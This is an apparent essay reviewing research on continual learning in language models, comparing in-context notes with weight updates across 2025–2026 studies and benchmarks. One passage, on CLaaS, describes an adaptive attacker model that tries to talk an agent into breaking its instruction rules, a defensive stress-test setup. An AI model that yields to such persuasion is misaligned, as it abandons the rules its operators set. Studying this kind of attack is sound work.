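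nathom, in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, objects to relying on frequent retraining. Adding successful work sessions to each month's training improves a model's general knowledge of the world, but the model's grasp of its current situation still exists only in its cache. This is a good argument against retraining alone. *Prosaic Continual Learning* has an answer to it, since the notes are supposed to record the situation.

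One commenter on the essay compared the scheme to a person who relies too heavily on notes, whereas an expert has the subject built into memory. The essay's author replied that people need long-term memory because they can keep only about ten things in mind at once, while a model can keep a million tokens in its context. This reply answers the point about access to facts, but it doesn't show that a model can use a million tokens of unfamiliar theory as fluently as an expert uses what they know.

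Amodei has also suggested that longer contexts might be enough. Byrnes reads him as saying it is at least possible that they would be enough on their own, even for the "country of geniuses". Transformer reports that in August 2025 Amodei called continual learning less difficult than it seems. Epoch AI adds that a model could use idle time to connect new information with what it already has, and that a trained cache might store tacit knowledge better than text does. Such a cache would weaken the objection that some skills can't be put into words, although training one takes gradient steps.

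### Patel and Sutton on learning from experience

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) starts from what employers pay people for. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this answer missed the point, because a human assistant learns how a particular lab prepares its slides without anyone building a training pipeline, and then learns the next small task the same way. He says every job involves a hundred such tasks a day.

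He also cites AI companies' spending on reinforcement learning environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that most of this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, before release, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. In December 2025 he expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years.

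None of this requires the learning to happen in the weights. Patel wants a model that can learn from ordinary feedback and generalise, and a frozen model that did so from its notes would satisfy him. A reader replied under his essay that, with enough varied reinforcement learning, models might become general agents that work out each new situation as they go, using notes to themselves. The reader added that a large group of agents could also notice which skills they lacked, build training environments for them and update the shared model. The group might need 1,000 times more data than a person does, but could still learn faster with tens of thousands of copies collecting it. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, since nobody can practise it in 1,000 wars at once.

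Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the idea of a separate training phase. "All learning is continual," he says in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with him and his former student. He thinks the AI field is odd for needing a special term for it. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They call the use of synthetic data "a big mistake".

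Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent knows is therefore an approximation, which it has to keep updating as its circumstances change. This is a good reason to doubt that developers can prepare a model for everything in advance, as Nesov expects them to try with a billion generated tasks. It's a weaker argument for changing the weights, because an agent that rewrites its notes is also updating an approximation. To conclude that the weights must change, Sutton also has to claim that notes can't hold enough, or can't hold the right kind of thing.

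Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. If he's right, one of the main practical objections to weight updates no longer holds. Saka's experience of training a model on 30 facts suggests that ordinary fine-tuning, at least, hasn't solved forgetting.

### The proofs of 2026

As everyday evidence for his view, Byrnes cited the billions of dollars a year that AI companies spend on pretraining data, and reports from people doing very original work that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. He also said that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models hadn't come up with useful new conceptual frames. Later in 2026, AI systems solved a series of famous open problems, which provide a much harder test of his claim about new frames.

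In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Physics World quotes Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, as saying that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". OpenAI says the model applied sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory to an elementary question in geometry. Even if it is ingenious, the disproof uses existing concepts in a new way, which Byrnes never said models couldn't do.

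The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October with hundreds of other results, is better evidence of invention. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a code here is a redundant way of encoding data). The code uses a strange recursive construction and is neither the long code nor the short code, the two she would have expected.

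In November an internal Claude model at Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, which happens to be a statement about matrices. The determinant of a 2×2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad - bc$, and its permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger matrices, both are sums of products that take one entry from each row and column, but only the determinant has minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of an $n \times n$ matrix with a number of additions and multiplications that grows polynomially in $n$. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, according to the new proof, the permanent needs at least

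$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

such operations. A polynomial $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$, so this eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI released its own proof the same day, with an exponent of 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports.

The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks this work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. But he was judging the technique, and a powerful new technique may or may not contain a concept that others will use.

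The way models write makes it harder to judge whether their ideas are new. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one OpenAI proof goes through pages of routine set-up and then presents its crucial step, a particular way of aligning quantum states, as if it were obvious. He hopes to hear from experts who find the calculations familiar. Moshkovitz couldn't read the Unique Games paper without help from an AI. Mathematicians will probably need months to decide which of these ideas are new.

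The proofs still count against the strongest version of Byrnes's argument. A model that invents a code has to define it, then prove facts about an object that wasn't in its training data. If the model's weights were frozen while it worked, it was using its own new concept from context, so the definition can't have been gibberish to it on each new pass. Byrnes could reply that a new code is one step away from codes the model already knew, while someone who has never met linear algebra is dozens of steps from eigenvectors. That's reasonable, but it changes his claim from saying that a frozen model can't learn new concepts from context to saying that it can't learn those too far from what it already knows.

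He has another reply, which he made early in the year to a commenter impressed by an AI mathematics system. He said the system used the Lean proof checker to decide whether a proof was valid, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Unique Games Conjecture also come with Lean versions. A checker lets a system discard thousands of bad attempts, so persistence can make up for some lack of understanding, but the system still has to come up with the construction itself.

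Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. At ten tokens a line, the proof would fill 174 million-token context windows, so no model could have had it all in context at once. Most of it must have relied on short statements of results proved elsewhere, which is how Alex expects written notes to work. However, much of the code may be routine, and a checker guaranteed the statements, while an engineer's notes have no such guarantee.

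None of these accounts says whether the weights changed during the work, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) is one of the more detailed. It reports that an internal research model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. That description fits either a frozen model reasoning at length or a system that trained on the problem, as AlphaProof did at the 2024 olympiad. Until the companies say which it was, the proofs show what AI systems can do with new ideas but can't show that frozen weights were enough.

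### Running the experiment

Byrnes said that nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment, and nobody seems to have published one like it since. First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, came closer than most tests. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data and gave AI models a week to answer them. The models solved over half, with varying amounts of human help. But they had presumably read plenty about the fields the questions came from, so First Proof didn't test whether they could learn new concepts. Gemini 1.5's translations of an unfamiliar language from a grammar book have a similar weakness, since the model had already learned about nouns and verbs from other languages.

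A proper version would be expensive and awkward. Quantum mechanics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning all use linear algebra, so the filter would have to remove much of modern science and engineering. The resulting model might fail simply because it was worse at reasoning.

The experiment would therefore need to compare two copies of the filtered model. One would get the textbooks in its context, with as much room for notes and reasoning as it could use. The other would train on the same textbooks, along with paraphrases and exercises, using a similar amount of compute. If only the trained copy could answer the tricky questions, that would strongly support Byrnes. If both failed, a few textbooks were too little data for either method, and the result would not be evidence about frozen weights.

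## Context against weights in controlled experiments, 2025 to 2026

Several groups have run smaller comparisons of this kind, testing a model that reads new material in its context against a copy that trains on it. Which one does better depends on what the model has to learn and how much training the copy gets.

### Invented facts, read or trained on

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, which it couldn't have learned beforehand. One set describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned the model on sentences that put the name first, then gave it the description and had it pick the name. It was almost never right, because it tended to pick names that had come at the end of other training sentences.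 A copy with frozen weights and the whole set in its context picked the right name nearly every time.

A richer dataset covers 110 categories of animals and objects and replaces every noun, verb and adjective with an invented word, so "dogs are mammals" becomes something like "gruds are abmes". The model had to reverse these statements and draw conclusions from them. It again did better with the material in its context than when trained on it, though by a smaller margin, and neither method worked well for categories that the material barely mentioned. This resembles Byrnes's textbook test, but it uses new words for familiar ideas.

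Training caught up when the researchers had a model read the training set in its context and write out rephrasings, reversals and inferences, then trained on those too. The trained copy did about as well as the one reading from context, and in many cases better. So the weights could hold the facts in a usable form, but training on the raw sentences stored them in one direction only, much as Branwen had warned. The extra data spelled out in advance the inferences that the frozen copy makes when someone asks a question.

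On the largest sets, Lampinen and colleagues gave the frozen copy only an eighth of the documents, partly because the facts began to interfere with one another in long contexts.

### Twenty facts, one after another

An agent at work would have to learn its facts one at a time. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, training a LoRA adapter for each fact and merging it into the weights before starting the next. One fact is that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions ask for the fact itself, and others require using it, such as whether a zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

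They compared training data that repeated a single sentence in two formats with 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on one fact, the model given the repeated sentence could often state the fact but not use it. Its score was 26 to 28 percentage points lower when the grader required a correct answer to the question than when it accepted any statement of the fact. With varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

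The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of training data grew much wider as the model trained on more facts. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had trained on repeated sentences, and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, it scored 3% and 37%.

Most of this difference came from how they trained the later facts. In another experiment, they wrote one fact and then ten more, choosing either varied examples or repeated sentences separately for each part. The model still answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact when the later ten used varied examples, but 8% to 9% when the later ten used repeated sentences, however it had learned the first one.

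The model may retain more than its answers suggest. After the twentieth write, it answered every question wrong about some of the facts it had learned from repeated sentences. But the original statements of these facts kept a median of 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. About the same share of the model's wrong answers included material from a fact it had learned later. The newer training seems to have changed which fact the model recalls when asked a question, although the log-probability of one sentence is indirect evidence for this.

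Training the model on twenty facts also damaged its other abilities, even with varied examples. Its average score on a mix of maths, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. It also got worse at using unfamiliar facts in its prompt, from 83.3% to 73.9%. This weaker ability to learn from context is a serious drawback for an agent that relies on both context and weight updates.

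A standard remedy, which pushes each adapter's changes in different directions from earlier adapters' changes, made little difference. O'Neill and colleagues didn't mix earlier facts into the later training, though, and most of the facts contradicted what the model already knew. The repeated sentences also moved the weights further than the varied examples did, which may explain part of the extra forgetting.

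### Turning a context into an adapter

Context distillation starts from what the model does when it can read the material. A teacher copy has the document $c$ in its context and answers a question $x$. A student copy sees only the question, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match the teacher's:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\theta+\Delta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

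The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero when they match. Suppose someone asks whether to run the script after editing the `schema` folder. The teacher, which has the rule in its context, gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and the student gives it 5%. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.95)$, or about 2.4 nats. Training lowers it, and in doing so searches for the single weight change that the proofs of Dherin and colleagues couldn't guarantee. The change only has to work approximately, on the sort of questions people ask.

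Saka used this method for the adapter that judged new cases almost as well as a model with the rule in its prompt. When he instead trained the model on the text of the rule, it could recite the rule perfectly, but its judgments stayed at chance. Distillation can also fail. In the twenty-fact sequence, O'Neill and colleagues used the current model as the teacher, so the teacher carried any damage from training on earlier facts. Three versions of distillation retained 13% to 31%, compared with 46% for training directly on varied examples.

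Distilling each document separately is slow, since it takes a set of questions and many gradient steps. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to produce the finished adapter directly. A network that outputs another network's weights is called a hypernetwork, and theirs works as follows:

1. The frozen language model reads the document, and the hypernetwork takes the vectors that each layer produces.
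2. From these, it outputs the thin matrices $A$ and $B$ of a LoRA adapter for each layer.
3. If the document is long, it processes one chunk at a time and joins the resulting matrices. Five chunks with adapters of rank 8 give one adapter of rank 40, so the capacity grows with the text.

Before release, the hypernetwork trains by gradient descent on a large collection of documents and questions, using the same KL objective. It then processes a new document in less than a second.

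In one test, the model had to report a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. The base model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, can read only about 8,000 tokens. With an adapter from the hypernetwork and none of the text in its context, it reported the number correctly almost every time for texts of up to 40,000 tokens. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, while putting the text in the context needed over 12 gigabytes.

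Tandon and colleagues' model kept almost nothing of a similar pass-key in its weights. Saka's updates didn't make up for missing context either, even when the model only had to sort Supreme Court cases by subject. It scored 65% with the whole text in its context. With only the end, it scored 40%, whether or not it had first trained on the whole text. The weights can hold details from a document, but ordinary next-token training doesn't put them there. The hypernetwork had been trained on thousands of short texts with a number to find, so it had learned what to keep. On SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension, it reached 82.5% of the model's score with the passage in context.

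With these methods, reusing a context takes less compute, and its information remains available after the session ends. They don't obviously help the model understand anything it couldn't understand from the context, because the student learns to imitate the teacher. If Byrnes is right that a frozen model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook, distilling the textbook into the weights would train the student to reproduce the teacher's errors.

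### Four streams of agent tasks

In the most thorough comparison so far, Mirtaheri and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B four streams of related tasks, 109 in total. The streams involve fixing bugs in the Python library xarray (22 tasks), organising files through an app's programming interface (21), measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory (22) and repairing faulty queries to a financial database (44). Tasks in a stream share an environment, so what the agent finds out on one may help with the next.

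For each new task, the agent makes 16 separate attempts with the same context and weights, and only these count towards its score. It then learns from the results, makes another round or two of unscored attempts at the same task, and moves on. As in dynamic evaluation, the agent is scored on each task before learning from it, so the score reflects only what it learned from earlier tasks. The researchers ran every method on five different orderings of each stream.

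To learn in context, the agent rereads up to about 76,000 tokens of transcripts from past attempts. It keeps either the best attempt from every round or only successful ones, and when space runs out, it either drops the oldest or stops adding more, which makes four possible policies.

To learn in its weights, the agent trains a LoRA adapter that persists through the stream, using one of two rules. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning. It compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the average of its round,

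$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

and makes the tokens of attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets 0.75 and each failure −0.25. SDPO is a form of context distillation, in which the teacher also sees a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, feedback on the failure.

The fourteen methods are four context policies, two training rules and the eight pairings of a policy with a rule. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best context policy, which keeps successful attempts until the space is full.

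| What changes | xarray | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, by SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

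Context alone gained 20.6 points, and GRPO alone gained 8.2. Even the weakest context policy, at 43.5%, beat GRPO. Part of the reason is that when all 16 attempts at a bug fail, the formula makes every $A_i$ zero, so GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. A failed transcript in the context still shows where things are in the repository.

Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised the mean by only another 2.2 points. This difference alone is weak evidence, because the standard errors of the two means are 1.0 and 1.3 and success on the file tasks fell. The study as a whole gives stronger evidence for combining the two. GRPO raised the mean under all four context policies, and under one of them it gained 6.3 points and helped in all 20 streams. It also helped on two further sets of tasks, though each set was tested in only one order.

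The agent didn't need much history to improve. On xarray, a policy that kept the best attempt from every round ran out of space after about four tasks, yet the agent scored 35.6%. Its xarray score also improved when the researchers swapped in transcripts from the other three environments, so not all of the gain came from knowledge of xarray. Agents with transcripts left far fewer attempts unfinished, and some of what they learned may have been to submit an answer before running out of turns.

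### Checks that the agent stopped making

The agent looked things up less when its context included past attempts. It read less code, hardly consulted the app's documentation and surveyed fewer rooms in the laboratory. This is sensible when a transcript already contains the answer, but the agent also skipped checks that depended on the current task. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first.

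Adding GRPO brought many of these checks back while lookups stayed low. On the database tasks, the share of attempts with a query fell at first, as it did with context alone, and then recovered. The agent also more often reran tests after editing code and looked at the result before finishing a file task. In one task, it had to split a $119 bill between four people. In one attempt with context alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted immediately. With GRPO as well, it asked for $29.75, read the requests back and then submitted. All 16 attempts with GRPO succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 without it.

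Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that transcripts encourage shortcuts and that rewards correct the ones that fail. SDPO restored the checks less consistently. They suspect this is because its teacher also reads past attempts in its context and may take the same shortcuts. They haven't shown that the extra checks caused the extra successes. In the last database task of one stream, the unadapted agent and the one trained by GRPO queried the database in every attempt, but the agent using context never did. All three failed because the grader required the rows in an order that the task didn't mention.

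They also tested a finished agent on xarray tasks it had already seen. It solved 43.8% with both its adapter and its transcripts, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the transcripts alone. The adapter had therefore stored something that lasted without the transcripts in context, though on familiar tasks this could be memorised answers.

### Tasks where the weights do most of the work

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *CLaaS*. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, must follow complicated rules in its instructions while another model tries to talk it into breaking them. The other model adapts as the agent improves. The agent meets each of 100 scenarios once, and the last column below shows its success rate on all of them at the end.

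| Method | Later scenarios, before training on them | All scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | not reported | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Weights, by PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Weights, by SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The context method also forgot more. Its score on earlier scenarios fell 8.9 points from its best result to its final one, compared with 4.2 points for SDPO.

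SDPO did worst in one study and best in the other. The kind of task probably explains some of the difference. An agent can look up a file's location in a transcript, but it has no such fact to look up when an attacker keeps changing its approach. It needs a habit of sticking to its instructions, which training can strengthen across many different conversations. The amount of training also differed. Fallah and colleagues reuse each stored conversation for up to 50 updates, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues' version of SDPO takes three steps per task. Fallah and colleagues also tried only one way of using context, so a better choice of examples might have narrowed the gap.

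Fallah and colleagues' method is also closer to real work than GRPO in that it learns from a single attempt. GRPO needs many attempts at the same task, each in a fresh copy of the environment, but an agent that has emailed a client can't go back and try 15 other emails.

The clearest evidence for changing the weights comes from mathematics. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternate reinforcement learning with GEPA, a method for improving prompts. In GEPA, a language model reads the agent's failures and proposes rewrites, and the method keeps the prompts that work best on different problems. They then tested the trained weights and prompts separately. On maths problems, success rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from the weights. On checking claims against several documents, the new weights alone scored 11.6%, the new prompts alone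 10.6%, and the two together 21.2%.

The maths skill ended up in the weights, which makes sense because even a good prompt can't contain the solution to the next problem. But the maths run used a different starting model from the others, because ordinary Qwen3-8B was already too good at the problems. The replacement model was worse at following instructions, which would have made any prompt less useful.

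Differences in training length may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' tests, the model has to find a path through a graph, which it almost never manages at first. With reinforcement learning alone, rewards stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With GEPA, they began to appear around step 50, because written feedback, unlike a reward of zero, shows where a path went wrong. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, GRPO took eight steps per task, or between 168 and 352 in a whole stream. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but the streams could easily have ended before the weight updates began to help. On the database tasks, the longest stream, GRPO alone did about as well as context alone.

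Saka found a similar effect of data in a test of legal reasoning. Qwen3-8B chose the right legal holding in 69% of cases with no examples and 66.5% with a few in its prompt. An adapter trained on 256 labelled cases scored 74.5%, and one trained on 1,024 scored 77.5%. The comparison isn't matched, because the model was never given 1,024 cases in its context.

All these agents were small models, and in the two studies of task streams, only an adapter's weights could change. Mirtaheri and colleagues also switched off the model's reasoning mode. A stronger model might need fewer examples in its context, or learn more from each update, so the results don't settle which approach would work better for frontier models. Each stream also had no more than 100 tasks.

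Longer training of the weights alone can also make it harder for a model to learn new tasks. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on maths, then on claim checking. After reinforcement learning alone on maths, it learned almost nothing about claim checking, but after combined training of prompts and weights, it learned nearly as well as a fresh model. The researchers think this is because the prompts had absorbed details of the first task, so the weights didn't have to change as much. In a longer sequence of tasks, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone improved only from 18.5% to 21.1% in 200 steps of learning to predict the output of computer programs. The combined method reached 39.8%.

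### When the facts themselves change

An agent sometimes has to replace what it knows as well as add to it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B under several kinds of change, and none does well under every kind.

SDFT, which trains on new material while pulling the model towards its own earlier predictions, was the most reliable method for learning unrelated subjects in sequence. It was the only one to finish at or above its starting level on all three subjects. GEPA learned financial questions very quickly, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote its prompt for biology. The test allowed only one prompt, which each new subject could overwrite. A harness could save the finance prompt and reload it, so this kind of forgetting is easier to prevent than damage to the weights.

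SDFT's conservative updates were a weakness when facts changed. The researchers tested the methods on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and facts that had not. SDFT struggled to learn the changes, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. GEPA learned the most changes because it could write new facts into the prompt, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned fewer changes, but its score on unchanged facts fell much less.

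GRPO did badly when the task was to read a company's annual report and predict whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. The feedback was mostly noise, so GRPO reinforced wrong answers, while SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to around 62%. However, there were few later years left to predict near the end of the sequence.

### Frozen agents that keep their feedback

Businesses that can't retrain a model can still store lessons from its earlier tasks. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job*, using 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four trials of each. The agent could search about 700 policy documents in every condition. In two conditions, it also wrote a short rule after each task and could search those rules later. The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

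Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of trials with no memory, 10.3% when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

These relative gains are large for agents whose weights never changed, but modest for agents that had seen the answers. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved only 22 at least once with corrections. It also often failed to repeat a success. After solving a task with the help of corrections, it solved it again on the next trial 65% of the time.

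The notes also helped a model that hadn't written them. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of trials when it read Claude Sonnet 5's rules, a higher rate than it reached even on its fourth trial with its own rules. Sonnet's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's rules, because the two models had solved different tasks.

Notes from one task helped little with others. The agent tried every task once before repeating any, so late in the first round its memory held lessons from dozens of other tasks. Its success in that round was still close to that of an agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task tends to depend on its own rule. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' streams, where tasks shared a codebase or a laboratory, a frozen agent did much better on tasks it had never seen.

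## Long tasks and ARC-AGI-3: how far frozen models improve as they work, 2025 to 2026

Those experiments mostly measured what an agent carries from one task to the next. A frozen model might also get better during a single long job, as people do. In 2025 Gwern Branwen argued that it mostly can't, and that this is why models given more time level off while people keep making progress.

### Errors that add up

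If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a task allows no mistakes, it will finish 37% of tasks that take 100 steps, 13% of those that take 200, and under 2% of those that take 400. Extra time lets the model retry and backtrack, but Branwen regards that as search with a fixed network. Jones's results in Hex showed that the gains from such search level off.

People seem to be different. Branwen observes that someone who fails at a step early on will often repeat it many times and soon get it right almost every time. If the error rate in the example halves after every 100 steps, the chance of success on a 400-step task is 15%, and it stays above 13% however long the task gets.

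A person may draw on an earlier success from millions of tokens back, counting sight, sound and movement, with other tasks in between. Branwen doubts that attention over a context window could explain this. He also asks why, if attention were a perfect substitute for gradient descent, nobody trains models by running trillions of tokens through linear attention. He expects a model that updated its weights as it worked would fail less abruptly on longer tasks and level off at a higher success rate. He cites as evidence ARC and Claude Plays Pokémon, a public experiment in which Claude kept getting stuck in loops while trying to finish the game.

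One reader answered that models need to learn better from fewer examples, which has little to do with whether they learn continually. Another expected faster progress on long tasks once developers gave agents memory systems. Either improvement could happen without changing the weights during use.

### EdgeBench: at least 12 hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's research group Seed, tracks how agents improve while they work on one task for at least 12 hours. Its 134 tasks include rewriting production software, building machine-checked proofs, and playing games that take people tens of hours to master. Human experts' recorded effort averages 57 hours per task.

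The agent can test its work any number of times in its own workspace, and can submit it to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, three times on each task, using the coding harnesses Codex and Claude Code. These harnesses don't train the model, so whatever an agent learned during a run was in its context and its files.

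Averaged over all the tasks, the best score an agent had reached by time $t$ closely followed the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the agent has reached half of it, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. For illustration, take a ceiling of 60 points, a $t_{\text{mid}}$ of 4 hours and a $\beta$ of 1. The agent then has 30 points after 4 hours, 45 after 12 and 54 after 36. Fitting the curve to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour average to within about a point. The same form fitted runs of 28 hours, and runs of 72 hours for two models on 18 tasks.

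So frozen agents level off. A curve that rises steadily with the logarithm of time and has no ceiling fitted much worse than the S-shaped curve, with a typical error of 0.72 points instead of 0.39. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the evidence for a slowdown is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula above. Progress on single tasks was less smooth than the averages, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks.

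This is weaker support for Branwen than it looks, because the scores have a maximum and any learner would slow down on the way to it. The ByteDance researchers explain the shape by treating a task as a network of parts, in which solving one part helps with its neighbours. Let $x$ be the share of the parts solved and $u$ the logarithm of time. In the simplest case, where every solved part helps equally with every unsolved one,

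$$\frac{dx}{du} = \beta x (1-x)$$

and the solution is the S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because few solved parts can help, and slow at the end because few parts are left. Nothing in this account depends on whether the solver's weights are frozen. To test Branwen's comparison, someone would need learning curves for people on the same tasks, and the experts' total hours don't provide them.

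An agent's best score can rise even if the agent isn't learning. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, even if it forgets everything between attempts. Comparing one continuous run with a series of fresh starts is a better test of learning. Agents did better in continuous runs, so they were using something from the earlier hours. *EdgeBench* also reports that a longer context helped agents retain what they had learned.

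Across models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning has doubled about every three months, which would be a factor of 16 in a year. These models all kept their weights fixed while they worked, so the gains came from new models and better harnesses. This agrees with Branwen's claim that progress comes from training better networks. But the better networks were better at learning from context, which the first reader had said was missing.

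### ARC-AGI-3

Branwen's other example, ARC, changed format in March 2026, when ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3. The first two versions showed the solver a few worked examples. In the third, the solver plays an unfamiliar game and has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the set-up in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and the actions it may take, but no list of objects and no instructions. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

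Success therefore depends on learning quickly as well as finishing. An agent that needs 300 actions to discover that a key opens a door loses most of the credit for the level, even if it then opens the door. Later levels build on the same game, so a player who remembers what worked needs fewer actions.

Frozen models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. People can solve all of the games, so at that point ARC-AGI-3 looked like good evidence for Branwen's view.

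### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On the next move, the model could read its past actions and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

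The harness also dropped the oldest messages whenever the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the model could see only about the last 40 screens. By the third level, the screen that showed what a switch did on the first level might no longer be in the model's context.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. The first keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation. The second, compaction, replaces the conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

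Both runs used the same weights, so the first score greatly understated what the frozen model could learn from its context. OpenAI also says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible to them. The result therefore partly reflects training, because the official harness put the model in a situation it hadn't been trained for.

Compaction can lose details that matter later. Patel complained in 2025 that Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation he had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for it. In ARC-AGI-3 the alternative was to lose the old material altogether, so even an imperfect summary was an improvement.

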